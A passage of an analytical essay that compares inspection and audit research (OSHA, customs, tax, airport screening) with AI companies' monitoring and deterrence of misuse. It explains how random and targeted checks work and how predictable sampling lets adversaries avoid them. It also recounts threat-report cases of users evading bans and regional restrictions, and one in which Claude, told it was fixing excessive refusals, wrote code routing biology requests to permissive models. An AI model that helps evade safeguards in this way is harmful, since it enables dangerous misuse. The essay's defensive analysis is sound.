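Duflo and colleagues then modeled the regulator's choices and simulated other policies. They estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution. This estimate depends on the model, because the experiment compared plants that got extra random inspections with plants that didn't.

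Targeting may be unusually easy with factories. A plant that polluted heavily last year probably has much the same equipment this year, so an inspector's experience stays useful. Someone misusing an AI model, however, can reword a request in a minute.

Random inspections did better in the United States, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) first shortlisted workplaces by risk. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied an OSHA program that assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%.

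The online appendix to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* describes how OSHA randomly chose workplaces to inspect. Each year OSHA put about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary list and about 7,000 with the next-highest on a secondary list. If a local office couldn't inspect its whole primary list, it entered the number it could manage into software, which picked that many at random. Offices that finished the primary list did the same with the secondary one. The researchers compared two groups of cases from 2001 to 2010: 6,977 in which the software had picked a workplace and 9,164 in which it hadn't.

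For every 100 full-time workers, workplaces on the primary list averaged 12.8 injuries a year that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer. The average was 7.0 on the secondary list and 2.3 across all private workplaces. The 9% drop therefore shows the effect of random inspections within a high-risk tier, and random inspections across all American workplaces might not work as well.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012), an earlier study by the same researchers, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In their summary for The Regulatory Review, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the researchers report that injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%.

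OSHA's random draw also produced the data needed for better targeting. If inspectors had picked the workplaces, a later fall in injuries might have reflected their choices instead of the inspections. Because software chose at random among workplaces on the same list, Johnson and colleagues could estimate where an inspection helped most. They found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. Either method would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade.

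OSHA's lists already targeted workplaces, but they relied on old information. The 2008 lists, for example, used injuries from 2006. A workplace that had a bad year may since have fixed the problem, while another may have become dangerous.

### When a model learns only from the cases it chose

A model that selects cases for inspection also determines its own future training data. An inspector finds out whether a case was a violation only by checking it, so the data doesn't show whether the cases the model passed over were violations. The resulting error is called selective-label bias.

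Suppose customs can inspect 100 shipments a week from two groups of importers. A model estimates that 10% of group A's shipments and 2% of group B's are fraudulent, so customs inspects only group A. Officers find about ten frauds a week, as predicted. If fraud in group B then rises to 20%, the inspection records stay the same and the model still appears accurate.

Suppose customs makes ten of the 100 inspections at random, and half of those fall on group B. After ten weeks, officers have checked 50 of group B's shipments and found about ten frauds, compared with the one predicted by the model's 2% rate. If group B's rate had stayed at 2%, the random checks would have found 0.6 frauds a week, while ten more checks on group A would have found 1.0. Random checking would then have reduced the number of frauds found by 0.4 a week, out of about ten.

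*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a paper on insurance claims, shows that always investigating the likeliest frauds can lead to "inconsistent learning", meaning that a model's estimates may never settle on the true values, however much data it collects. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), a research agenda, treats this selection bias as an open problem. It describes a conflict between exploiting the model's current predictions, by checking the most suspicious cases, and exploring, by checking the cases that would improve the model most.

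*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* also describes a compromise that selects claims at random, each with a chance proportional to its estimated probability of fraud. A claim rated at 40% is 20 times as likely to be investigated as one rated at 2%. This helps with cases the model underrates slightly, but less with those it misses completely. A harmful request that a classifier rates at 0.1% would be 1/400 as likely to be checked as one rated at 40%. If some checks are instead assigned uniformly at random, the request's chance of getting one of them doesn't depend on its score.

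### Simulations with customs records

Researchers can rarely measure selective-label bias, because nobody knows what was in the shipments that customs didn't open. But customs officers in three African countries had inspected nearly every import, and *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) uses their records to simulate inspecting only 10% of imports.

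The simulation began with a month of past records and 100% inspection, then cut the rate by ten percentage points a week until it reached 10%. Each week a model selected shipments to inspect and was retrained with the fraud results, which were available only for inspected shipments. One version used the model for every selection, and another made a tenth of the selections at random. The table shows the extra duty each method collected, as a share of what a perfect selection of the same size would have collected.

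| Country | Share of imports that were fraudulent | Model only | Model with 10% random | Random only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% | 7.9% |
| N | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% | 10.0% |
| T | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% | 11.1% |

In country T, the model-only system did little better than selecting shipments at random. Trade there changed quickly. For example, a country that had supplied little of one type of goods became the dominant source from 2017. The random checks themselves collected perhaps 1% of the total revenue on average, so nearly all of the improvement from adding them came from training the model on their results.

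In country T, each system inspected about 411,000 items over five years. The model-only system drew all of its items from 1,392 importers. The mixed system made about 41,000 exploratory checks on 8,744 importers, and its model then selected shipments from 7,944. Of the items that only the mixed system's model chose, 36.4% were fraudulent, compared with 5.9% of those that only the model-only system chose. The lower rate is below the country's average. The model-only system had kept selecting importers it had already inspected, even though many of their shipments were honest.

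One importer made 59 declarations between January 2015 and August 2017. Eight were fraudulent, and none was inspected. An exploratory check then found a fraud, and the updated model caught later ones. In the simulation, the model-only system never caught this importer.

Kim and colleagues also tried exploration methods that favor shipments for which the model's predictions are uncertain and avoid checking many similar ones. When all checks in country T were exploratory, the best of these methods collected 49.5% of the achievable revenue, compared with 11.1% for random checks. When only a tenth of the checks were exploratory, the best method collected 57.7%, compared with 56.7% when that tenth was chosen at random. They advised customs offices to start with random exploration.

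Exploration based on uncertainty also has a weakness against blind spots. One of the weights in their method is

1 − 1.8 × |fraud score − 0.5|

This gives full weight to a shipment with a score of 0.5 but only a tenth of that weight to one the model rates as certainly honest. An adversary who has learned to look completely harmless therefore gets the lower weight. Kim and colleagues recognized that importers might work out how the model selects shipments, so one version of their system switches to purely random exploration when the model's recent results are poor.

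### How much should be random?

The best share of random checks varies a lot. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), from the same research group, added a fourth country and used a different model to test 11 shares from 0% to 100%. The best share was 20% in country C, 10% in country T, and zero in countries M and N. Kim and colleagues had found small gains from random checks in M and N, so those gains may have depended on the model or on the inspection rate, which Mai and colleagues cut to 2% in country M. Kim and colleagues also found no gain in a test on a year of artificial data.

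The best share of random checks also changed over time. In country C, targeting every check worked best until 2018, after which making 20% of checks random worked best. An authority that had tested random checks in 2017 would have had good reason to drop them shortly before they became useful.

Mai and colleagues therefore designed a system that adjusts the share over time. It explores more when new shipments look different from those of the past four weeks, and it also takes into account which shares have recently worked well. The system helped most with shipments by importers new to customs. In country T, it collected 13.2% of the achievable revenue from these shipments, compared with 1.1% for the model-only system.

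But the adjustments were imperfect. In country M, where random checks weren't needed, the adaptive system collected 88.6% of the achievable revenue in the last six months, compared with 96.6% for targeting alone. The measure of change also wasn't a clear guide to the best share of random checks. It ended at about 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in both country C and country N, but the best share was 20% in one and zero in the other.

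Both customs studies replayed old records, so importers couldn't respond to the new policy. The records also came from countries where importers could expect an inspection almost every time. If customs had inspected only 10% of imports, more people might have tried fraud, and some would have studied how the system chose what to inspect. That could make random checks more valuable than they appeared in the simulations, or change the kinds of fraud so much that inspecting 10% wouldn't be enough.

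AI misuse probably resembles country T more than the Gujarat factories, because new ways of evading safeguards appear quickly. But harmful requests may be far rarer than customs fraud. The 41,000 exploratory checks in country T found about 2,400 frauds for the model to learn from. If 0.01% of requests are harmful, the same number of random checks would include about four harmful ones. To include 2,400, the company would have to check 24 million requests, which is feasible for software but not for people.

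A company could instead draw its sample from topics where harm is more common, such as virology, much as OSHA drew from its lists of dangerous workplaces. It would find more harmful requests per check, but it would still need to check a smaller sample of other requests in case someone has disguised a virology question as something unrelated.

### Privacy

Unlike targeted checks, random checks fall mostly on people who have given no reason to be checked. If an AI company randomly samples 5% of conversations, someone who has 20 conversations a month has a 64% chance each month of having at least one selected.

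The effects of random checking depend on whether software or people do it. If software examines the sample and passes only the conversations it flags to a human reviewer, and it wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the same user has about a 1% chance each month that a person will read one. But then the reviewers see nothing that the software misses, so a shared blind spot can last. To find one, people have to read some conversations that no classifier has flagged. The company can reduce the intrusion by keeping that sample small and removing names, but it can't avoid it altogether.

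If a company doesn't store a customer's data, it can't sample that customer's requests for later review, however high its sampling rate is for other customers.

### Keeping the draw unpredictable

Random selection is common in customs. Korea Customs Service slides published by the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum show it alongside fixed rules and AI data mining. They also show an exemption from inspection for large companies that the system has selected repeatedly. The exemption spares honest firms some trouble, but if it also covers random selection, an employee of an exempt firm who wants to smuggle knows that the firm's shipments are now less likely to be inspected.

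Staff can undermine random selection by choosing which results to act on. To limit this, OSHA's program let local offices decide how many workplaces to inspect but not which ones. Offices normally got a new random set only after working through the last one, so they couldn't keep drawing until they liked the result. Workplaces didn't learn that they were on the list until an inspector arrived. Even so, about 22% of the workplaces that the software picked had no completed inspection under the program four years later. Some may have closed, but if inspectors tend to skip distant or difficult sites, those sites are less likely to be inspected than the official rate suggests.

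Corrupt staff can go further and manipulate the draw itself, as inspectors and brokers did at Madagascar's main port.

Software can accidentally make random checks predictable. A program that escalates every twentieth request checks 5% of traffic, but an adversary who can work out the count can avoid the check. A program might instead pick 5% of accounts and examine everything they send, perhaps because whole accounts are easier to analyze. This still checks 5% of traffic on average, but an adversary with one account now has a 95% chance of never being checked. The chance of catching at least one of 50 attempts is 5%, compared with about 90% when each request is drawn separately. A dashboard that reports only the share of traffic checked would not show the difference. A company can avoid this by making a fresh random draw for each request, or by changing the selected accounts often and unpredictably.

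## Does scrutiny deter misuse or move it elsewhere?

Closer checks make breaking the rules riskier, but they don't always reduce harm. With deterrence, would-be violators give up because the risk isn't worth it. With displacement, they move to a less guarded target. They may also keep breaking the rules at the same target in ways the checks miss. In all three cases, the authority finds fewer violations at the guarded target, so it needs other data to tell which has happened.

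| | Violations elsewhere | Random in-depth checks at the guarded target |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | No increase | Find fewer violations |
| Displacement | Increase | Find fewer violations |
| Failure to detect | No increase | Find as many as before |

Suppose an AI company tightens the safeguards on its best model, and confirmed misuse falls from 100 cases a month to 40. If reviewers of a random sample of conversations find as much misuse as before, the classifiers are missing more of it. If they find less, and confirmed misuse of the company's other models rises by 50 cases, most of the 60 cases have probably moved there. If misuse of those other models doesn't rise, the company still can't be sure anyone gave up, because it can't see what people do with its competitors' models.

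### Audit threats in Denmark and Brazil

Governments have tested deterrence by randomly varying the chance of an audit. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

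Both the earlier audits and the letters raised the income that people reported themselves. Neither affected income that a third party, such as an employer, reported directly to the authority. The first year's audits had found almost no tax evasion on that income, so there was little to deter. Evasion was substantial for self-reported income, but most income in Denmark is reported by third parties, so most Danes had little opportunity to cheat.

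The Danish tax experiment shows that the threat of an audit can change behavior before an audit takes place. It provides less evidence about how long the effect would last if the tax authority kept sending letters but audited few recipients. Many users of AI services can also respond to a threat by returning under a new identity, which Danish taxpayers can't do when they file.

*Audit risk and rent extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) describes an experiment with Brazil's federal audit agency that raised the audit risk for some local governments. The agency chose 120 municipalities at random and wrote to tell their mayors that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Each therefore had a 25% chance of an audit, compared with about 5% for the roughly 5,400 other municipalities in the country. The auditors then looked for irregularities in three areas.

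| Area | Effect of the higher audit risk | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public purchasing | Share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points | Paper trail makes violations easy to prove, and officials risk fines and jail |
| Health services | None found | Violations are hard to prove, and staff risk at most their jobs |
| Cash payments to poor families | None found | Most people already followed the rules |

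The share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing also fell, by about 10 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from purchases in which officials could limit competition and choose the supplier. Open auctions had less corruption to begin with, and the threat didn't change it.

The health results suggest that more checks alone may not deter violations. Patients complained that clinics were closed during opening hours, but staff could deny it, and an auditor who came later couldn't determine who was right. By contrast, with the cash payments, as with Danish wages, other people could already see most violations. A family's neighbors know roughly what it earns and how many children it has.

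Zamboni and Litschig say they can't rule out displacement. The auditors examined only federal money, so officials could have stolen local money instead, or waited until the risk returned to 5%. The group under threat was also small, with only 30 audited municipalities. They also review an earlier study from Puerto Rico, where audits shortly before an election cut corruption by about 67%. By the next round of audits, those municipalities were no less corrupt than the ones audited after the election.

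### When the attacker has little to lose

Some attackers have much less to lose than a corrupt official, who can lose a career. In *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011) asked whether the United States could deter nuclear smuggling without inspecting every shipping container. In their model, the government announces how many containers it will inspect and whether it will retaliate, and the smuggler then decides whether to try.

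Let *x* be the share of containers inspected and *b* the chance that an inspection finds the bomb. Success is worth *V* to the smuggler, and each attempt costs *k*. Retaliation costs the smuggler *R*(success) after a successful attempt and *R*(failure) after a failed one. With a single bomb, the smuggler can expect

(1 − *xb*) × (*V* − *R*(success)) − *xb* × *R*(failure) − *k*

Setting this to zero gives the share that the government has to inspect:

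*x* = (*V* − *R*(success) − *k*) / (*b* × (*V* − *R*(success) + *R*(failure)))

The table uses invented numbers: *V* = 100, *k* = 2, a 90% chance that an inspection finds the bomb, and retaliation that reduces the smuggler's payoff by 60.

| When the government retaliates | Share of containers it must inspect |
|---|---|
| Never | 109%, which is impossible |
| Only after a successful attempt | 106%, which is impossible |
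| Only after a failed attempt | 68% |
| After any attempt | 42% |

Retaliating only after a success makes the prize smaller but leaves failure almost free. Here, retaliation after failed attempts does more to deter.

Haphuriwat and colleagues ran their model on publicly available data and concluded that 100% inspection is probably necessary unless the attacker faces a credible threat of severe retaliation, in which case partial inspection may be enough. The basic inspection game has a similar condition that the penalty must reach a minimum size.

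The threat works only if the attacker believes it. Shan and Zhuang (2014), in *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons*, add a final stage in which the government decides whether to carry out its threat. It may back down if retaliation is expensive, if the public wouldn't reward it, or if breaking its word would do little damage to its reputation. A smuggler who expects this has less to fear, so the government must inspect more. Shan and Zhuang also consider retaliation against the state that supplied the weapon, since a state is easier to find and punish than a terrorist group.

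### What can an AI company threaten?

An AI company can ban an account, withdraw verified status, refer a user to the police, or sue. How much each of these hurts the user depends mostly on whether the company knows who they are.

| Penalty | Someone using one real identity | Someone with spare or stolen accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Loses a useful tool and possibly paid work | Pays for another account, or steals one |
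| Loss of verified status | Has to reapply and may be refused | Little, since the real owner loses the status |
| Referral to police | Risks prosecution | Little, unless investigators can identify the person |
| Civil suit | Legal fees and damages | Little, unless the company can find a defendant with assets |

Suppose a forbidden answer is worth $1,000 to someone and a replacement account costs $20. To deter that person when a ban is the only penalty, the company has to catch 98% of attempts. If the person would instead lose a verified account worth $4,000 to them, a catch rate of 20% is enough.

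How well police referrals deter misuse also depends on where the user lives and who employs them. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities in many cases, but some of the people it catches work for governments and have little reason to fear their own police. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a Chinese municipal cyber police unit that monitored dissidents and a consultant who built a mass surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service.

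A lawsuit could be more serious for a large company that uses fake accounts to copy a model, because the company can be identified and has assets to lose. The threat report describes no civil suits, but it names the companies Anthropic holds responsible, which may lose them some business. When accounts reach its models through resale services, Anthropic also tries to identify the organization behind them instead of banning the accounts one at a time. This resembles Shan and Zhuang's idea of punishing the state behind a smuggler.

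### Why did so few cases involve Anthropic's strongest models?

The threat report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. The people behind them used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos models.

That is only weak evidence that the stronger safeguards on Fable worked, because Fable's June launch and the suspension that followed meant people could use it on only about 65 of the period's 274 days. Mythos was open only to selected organizations. The report describes about three dozen cases besides distillation. If Fable handled a tenth of Anthropic's traffic while it was available, and misuse was equally common on every model, fewer than one of those cases would have involved Fable on average, and there would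 be a roughly 40% chance that none did. Anthropic also chose the cases for being notable and novel, so they aren't a random sample of misuse.

The distillation case is more informative because Anthropic could see what Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, did next. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities and gave up after the safeguards made the results worse. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". Data on Fable alone would have made this displacement look like deterrence.

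A researcher working on highly dangerous bird flu also ended up on weaker models. The researcher hid their location to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions and exchanged thousands of messages with the models over several weeks. All of these exchanges were with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic's classifiers blocked the work on its stronger models.

Other attackers wanted stronger models. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and all of them failed. In the process, he attacked about 30 AI companies in four days.

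Misuse of Fable may also have gone unseen. Keeping Fable traffic for 30 days should have made this misuse easier for Anthropic to find than misuse of other models, at least when several requests together revealed the purpose. But the fallback to Opus 4.8 may hide some of it, because a flagged request that Opus answered could be recorded as misuse of Opus.

On the evidence Anthropic gives, displacement best explains the cases of Zhipu and the bird flu researcher. Fable's short time on the market may explain much of the rest. Some people may also have given up, but there would be no case to report for them.

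### Returning after a ban

The report's clearest example of a ban that didn't deter misuse involves a platform that gave life scientists covert access to American AI models. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The company traced the application to the platform, banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the network the platform used to disguise its location.

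The operator returned within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. He changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code because he described the change as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit documents that emphasized the functions the virus lost rather than those it gained.

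Others had replacement accounts ready. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, the company quickly moved its traffic to another pool. The people behind a propaganda operation in Kenya returned to OpenAI's service, and OpenAI noticed and tipped off Anthropic.

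A ban deters attackers even less when they use stolen keys. One hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month using only other people's keys. He rotated the keys so that his requests blended in with the owners', and he broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. If the company cancels a stolen key, the thief loses access, but the owner has to pay the bill and repair the damage.

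Repeated bans still slow people down and force them to spend money, though these actors treated bans as a routine expense. Anthropic can also use what it learns from one account to recognize the next.

### When does displacement still reduce harm?

Scrutiny can still be worthwhile if it moves misuse to a weaker model. Anthropic estimates that the bird flu researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that a stronger model could have helped much more.

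Suppose a strong model's help is worth 100 to an adversary and the company catches 60% of attempts, so an attempt is worth 40 on average. A weaker model's help is worth 20 and the company catches 30% of attempts, so an attempt there is worth 14. If the company raises the catch rate on the strong model to 90%, an attempt there is worth only 10, and the adversary moves to the weaker model. If the adversary's gain equals the harm to others, harm falls from 40 to 14. Better safeguards on the strong model alone can't reduce it further, because the adversary can still use the weaker one.

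If an adversary knew all the options and switched targets only when the safeguards changed, they must have found the new target less attractive before the change. The switch therefore leaves them worse off. Other people can also end up worse off, because the adversary's gain may differ from the harm to others.

Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013), in *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*, found that an inspector with more resources can do worse because violations can move to a less inspected site. Suppose a violator gains 10 from an undetected violation at site A and 6 at site B, and being caught lowers either payoff by 10. The inspector loses 10 from a missed violation at either site and nothing from a caught one. If the inspector can inspect only 39% of the time, all inspections go to site A. The violator still chooses A, where a violation is worth 6.1 on average,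 and the inspector loses 6.1 on average. If inspections rise to 41%, the two sites become equally attractive to the violator. In equilibrium the violator goes to B half the time, where there are almost no inspections, and the inspector's average loss rises to about 8.

An inspector who can commit to a plan avoids this trap by announcing a 39% inspection rate at A and using the remaining inspections at B. An AI company can do something similar by strengthening the safeguards on its older models and its best one at the same time. It can't do this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

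Several people in the threat report used models that no company could switch off. The Malian surveillance platform ran on local models, so banning the consultant ended Claude's help with the software but didn't stop the surveillance. A Chinese military researcher ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defenses. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can make such substitutes better. Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to a model distilled from Claude, so a successful distiller may give future attackers a stronger model with fewer restrictions.

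Displacement also deprives the company of information. When someone moves to a self-hosted model, no provider can ban them or warn their targets. A company might therefore prefer to let a low-risk conversation continue while it investigates, but not one that could provide serious help with a weapon.

### Do identity checks deter attackers or burden honest users?

The case for identity checks is strongest where a request doesn't reveal its purpose. In two of Anthropic's biology cases, researchers redesigned toxins for what could have been medicines or weapons. Anthropic's classifiers let most of the work through, as intended, because they were built to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users. Identity checks may also deter misuse, because verified scientists have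 jobs and reputations to lose.

But determined criminals can get past identity checks. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies also defeated automated checks to create verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. In other cases he tricked victims into completing real checks and took over their verified sessions. Honest users still have to hand over documents that others may steal. In another case, criminals took hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers from a technology provider.

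The harm to honest users depends on whom the company checks. Suppose 100 of a million users are malicious. An identity check stops 70% of the malicious users who face it, but also drives away 2% of the honest ones because they lack the right documents or don't want to share them.

| Who must prove their identity | Malicious users stopped | Honest users lost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 | About 20,000 |
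| Accounts with signs of abuse (80% of malicious users, 1% of honest ones) | 56 | About 200 |

Checking only suspicious accounts stops four fifths as many malicious users as checking everyone, and loses a hundredth as many honest ones. Anthropic can require an identity check when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorized resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. Targeted checks do little against someone using a stolen account that looks normal. For capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, checking everyone who wants access may still be justified, since far fewer people need them and a single missed malicious user could do enormous harm.

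## How have errors in border and airport screening been measured?

Seizure counts don't include what officers missed. If seizures of a drug rise by 50%, officers may be catching a larger share, or smugglers may be sending 50% more. DHS's *Border Security Metrics Report* (2025) calls a similar difficulty with counting people who cross the border unlawfully the "denominator problem". An agency can't calculate its catch rate without knowing the total number of attempts, and it doesn't see most of the successful ones.

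CBP officers seized about 35,000 kilograms of cocaine in fiscal year 2021, or 3.0% of the estimated flow toward the United States. In 2022 they seized about 26,000 kilograms, or 2.2% of a slightly larger flow of nearly 1.2 million kilograms. These percentages are rough because the flow is an intelligence estimate that covers every route into the country, not only official crossings. If only half of the cocaine came through official crossings, officers there caught 4.4% of that half in 2022.

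A lack of attacks is just as hard to interpret. On TSA's 25th anniversary, Rahmanan noted in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (2026) that the agency could cite thousands of confiscated weapons and the absence of a second September 11. But security expert Bruce Schneier told her that the most important improvements were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know to fight back, neither of which depends on the checkpoint.

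Researchers and auditors have therefore tried other ways to find out what screening misses.

| Method | What it can estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Covert tests | Catch rate for the methods tested | How often real adversaries try, and methods nobody tested |
| Random examinations | Base rate and share of violations caught | Violations that are very rare or that a thorough search misses |
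| Planted X-ray images | Catch rate of the people reading the images | Metal detectors, bag searches and pat-downs |
| Program audits | Whether there is good evidence that a program works | Error rates that nobody has measured |

### Covert tests

In a covert test, the authority tries to get a prohibited item through its own screening. It knows the item is there, so it can count the misses. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that TSA screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests described in a report by the DHS inspector general.

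The miss rate was 96%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from 88% to 99%.

The interval allows for chance but not for a biased choice of tests. If all seventy attempts used the same hiding place, they might show only that screeners overlook that place. DHS keeps the details secret, but Roth (2015), its inspector general at the time, gave Congress some reassurance in his statement *TSA*. His staff had tested the checkpoint as a whole at eight airports of different sizes and got consistent results. Failures came from technology, procedures and human error. TSA's internal tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

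Testers may be better at smuggling than real adversaries. In 2013, TSA's head, John Pistole, called the agency's testers "super terrorists" because they knew its procedures and exactly which weaknesses to exploit. That objection doesn't apply well to the 2015 tests, since Roth said his testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. But the auditors still had less reason than real adversaries to look nervous, because they wouldn't be jailed if caught, and they weren't on a watchlist.

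Real adversaries may also do better than testers, because they can rehearse, bribe an airport worker or look for the weakest airport. Many passengers with a banned item, however, forgot it was in their bag and hadn't tried to hide it. Screeners probably catch a far larger share of those items, so the 96% figure shouldn't be applied to every gun or knife that reaches a checkpoint.

Tests can also make screening look better than it is if staff know about them. Defense Daily describes a 2009 investigation into a message on TSA's internal network that revealed the testers' appearance and methods. An official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general that the tests had been compromised.

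Repeating a covert test can show whether screening has improved. DHS OIG (2019) told Congress that TSA had spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training between a 2009 audit of checked baggage screening and the next one, but that screening had not improved when it was tested again.

Checkpoints may have improved a little. Fortune (2017) cited an ABC News source who put the failure rate in a new round of tests "in the ballpark" of 80%. If the testers again made 70 attempts, a fall from 96% to 80% would be too large to attribute to chance. But the number of attempts in the new round isn't public, and the testers may have used easier methods.

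The inspector general's office reported on another round in November 2025. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, investigators asked whether TSA had begun letting passengers keep their shoes on before its machines could reliably detect threats in footwear. DHS classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited it to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. Secrecy keeps a weakness from adversaries, but here it also kept the finding from the agency that had to fix the problem. By March 2026, the inspector general had received no formal response.

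### How much does a perfect record prove?

Suppose screeners pass 300 covert tests without a miss. If their true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when *m* is 1%, so the tests can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level.

If *n* tests produce no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 tests without a miss.

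Few authorities run that many tests. GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* counted 213 covert tests at US land crossings from fiscal year 2013 through 2018, and only seven of them tested radiation detection. CBP withheld the results. Even if officers had passed all seven, they could still miss up to 35% of radioactive sources, at 95% confidence. The rule of three gives 43%, because it is less accurate for so few tests. CBP also left 135 of the 213 tests out of its combined analyses, so it may have overlooked weaknesses that recurred at several crossings.

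The rule assumes that future attempts will resemble the tests. If adversaries use a method that the tests didn't cover, 3,000 perfect results are weak evidence that screeners will catch it.

### Random examinations

To estimate how many people are smuggling, which covert tests don't show, an authority can thoroughly examine a random sample of travelers, including people who gave officers no reason for suspicion. The share of the sample with a violation is an estimate of the base rate among the travelers it was drawn from.

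The US Customs Service, whose border work CBP now does, started a program of this kind in 1995, called COMPEX (short for compliance examination). In its later form, a computer randomly picks vehicles that officers have already cleared, and other officers search them for anything the first inspection missed.

| Travelers | Number | Examined closely | Major violations found | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
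| Chosen by officers | 20,000 | 20,000 | 200 | 1% |
| Cleared by officers | 980,000 | 10,000 at random | 8 | 0.08% |

If 0.08% of all 980,000 cleared travelers had a violation, officers missed 784 violators and caught 200 of 984, or about 20%. The targeted checks found violations at 12.5 times the rate of the random ones, so officers were choosing far better than chance, which would give a ratio of 1.

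Customs' real figures were similar. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) gives its estimates for fiscal year 2000.

| | Land crossings | Airports |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious violations caught | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| Effectiveness of targeted checks compared with random ones | 12.6 times | 15.6 times |

Targeting clearly worked, but about four fifths of serious violations still got through because Customs examined so few people. If "effectiveness" means yield, the two rows imply that officers closely examined only 1% or 2% of travelers, which is too few to find most violations even with checks 15 times better than chance.

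These estimates are uncertain because random samples turn up so few violations. In the invented example, finding eight violations in the sample is consistent with about 340 to 1,540 missed violations, so officers might have caught anywhere from 11% to 37% of all violations. DHS also assumes that close examinations find every violation. If they find only half, the true catch rate is half the estimate.

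The samples weren't always random, either. At Los Angeles International Airport, an inspector who watched two lines of passengers told GAO he always picked from the same one. At San Ysidro, the program left out people who crossed on foot or by bus, about a third of travelers. GAO also saw officers there only briefly examine a car that was supposed to get a thorough search. A hurried search finds fewer violations, which makes the catch rate look higher and the targeting look better.

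The immigration service estimated from a separate program that it stopped 42.4% of inadmissible travelers at airports and 20.3% at land crossings. These estimates are weaker still, because the service didn't choose the participating ports at random and even large ports examined only five people a day.

CBP later published a compliance rate, which is easy to mistake for a catch rate. It estimated that from fiscal year 2015 through 2018, more than 99% of private vehicles at land crossings carried only people who obeyed the law. But if one vehicle in 200 has a violation, 99.5% comply even if officers catch nobody. The share of major violations that officers caught is a better measure of their work, but CBP kept that figure secret. GAO found that the agency's target for it was lower than what it had already achieved in each of those four years.

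CBP considered extending random examinations to commercial trucks but decided they would hold up trade. Truck searches take longer, and the sample would have to be large because violations are less common. If one truck in 10,000 has a violation, finding ten takes about 100,000 searches.

In March 2020, when the pandemic cut travel, CBP suspended the program at land border crossings, where it was most useful. According to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), officials said it wouldn't operate in fiscal year 2026 and they didn't know when it would resume.

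Tax authorities can use random audits in the same way. In the experiment described earlier, Denmark's tax authority chose filers at random, so its audits showed how common detectable evasion was on each kind of income, which audits of suspicious filers alone couldn't have shown. A tax office could also compare the yields of random and targeted audits to see how well it chooses its targets. As at the border, the estimate leaves out whatever a thorough examination can't find, such as cash income with no records.

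### Fictional weapons and rare targets

Many airports test X-ray screeners with software that inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software reveals that the threat was fictional. Otherwise, it records a miss and notifies the screener of it.

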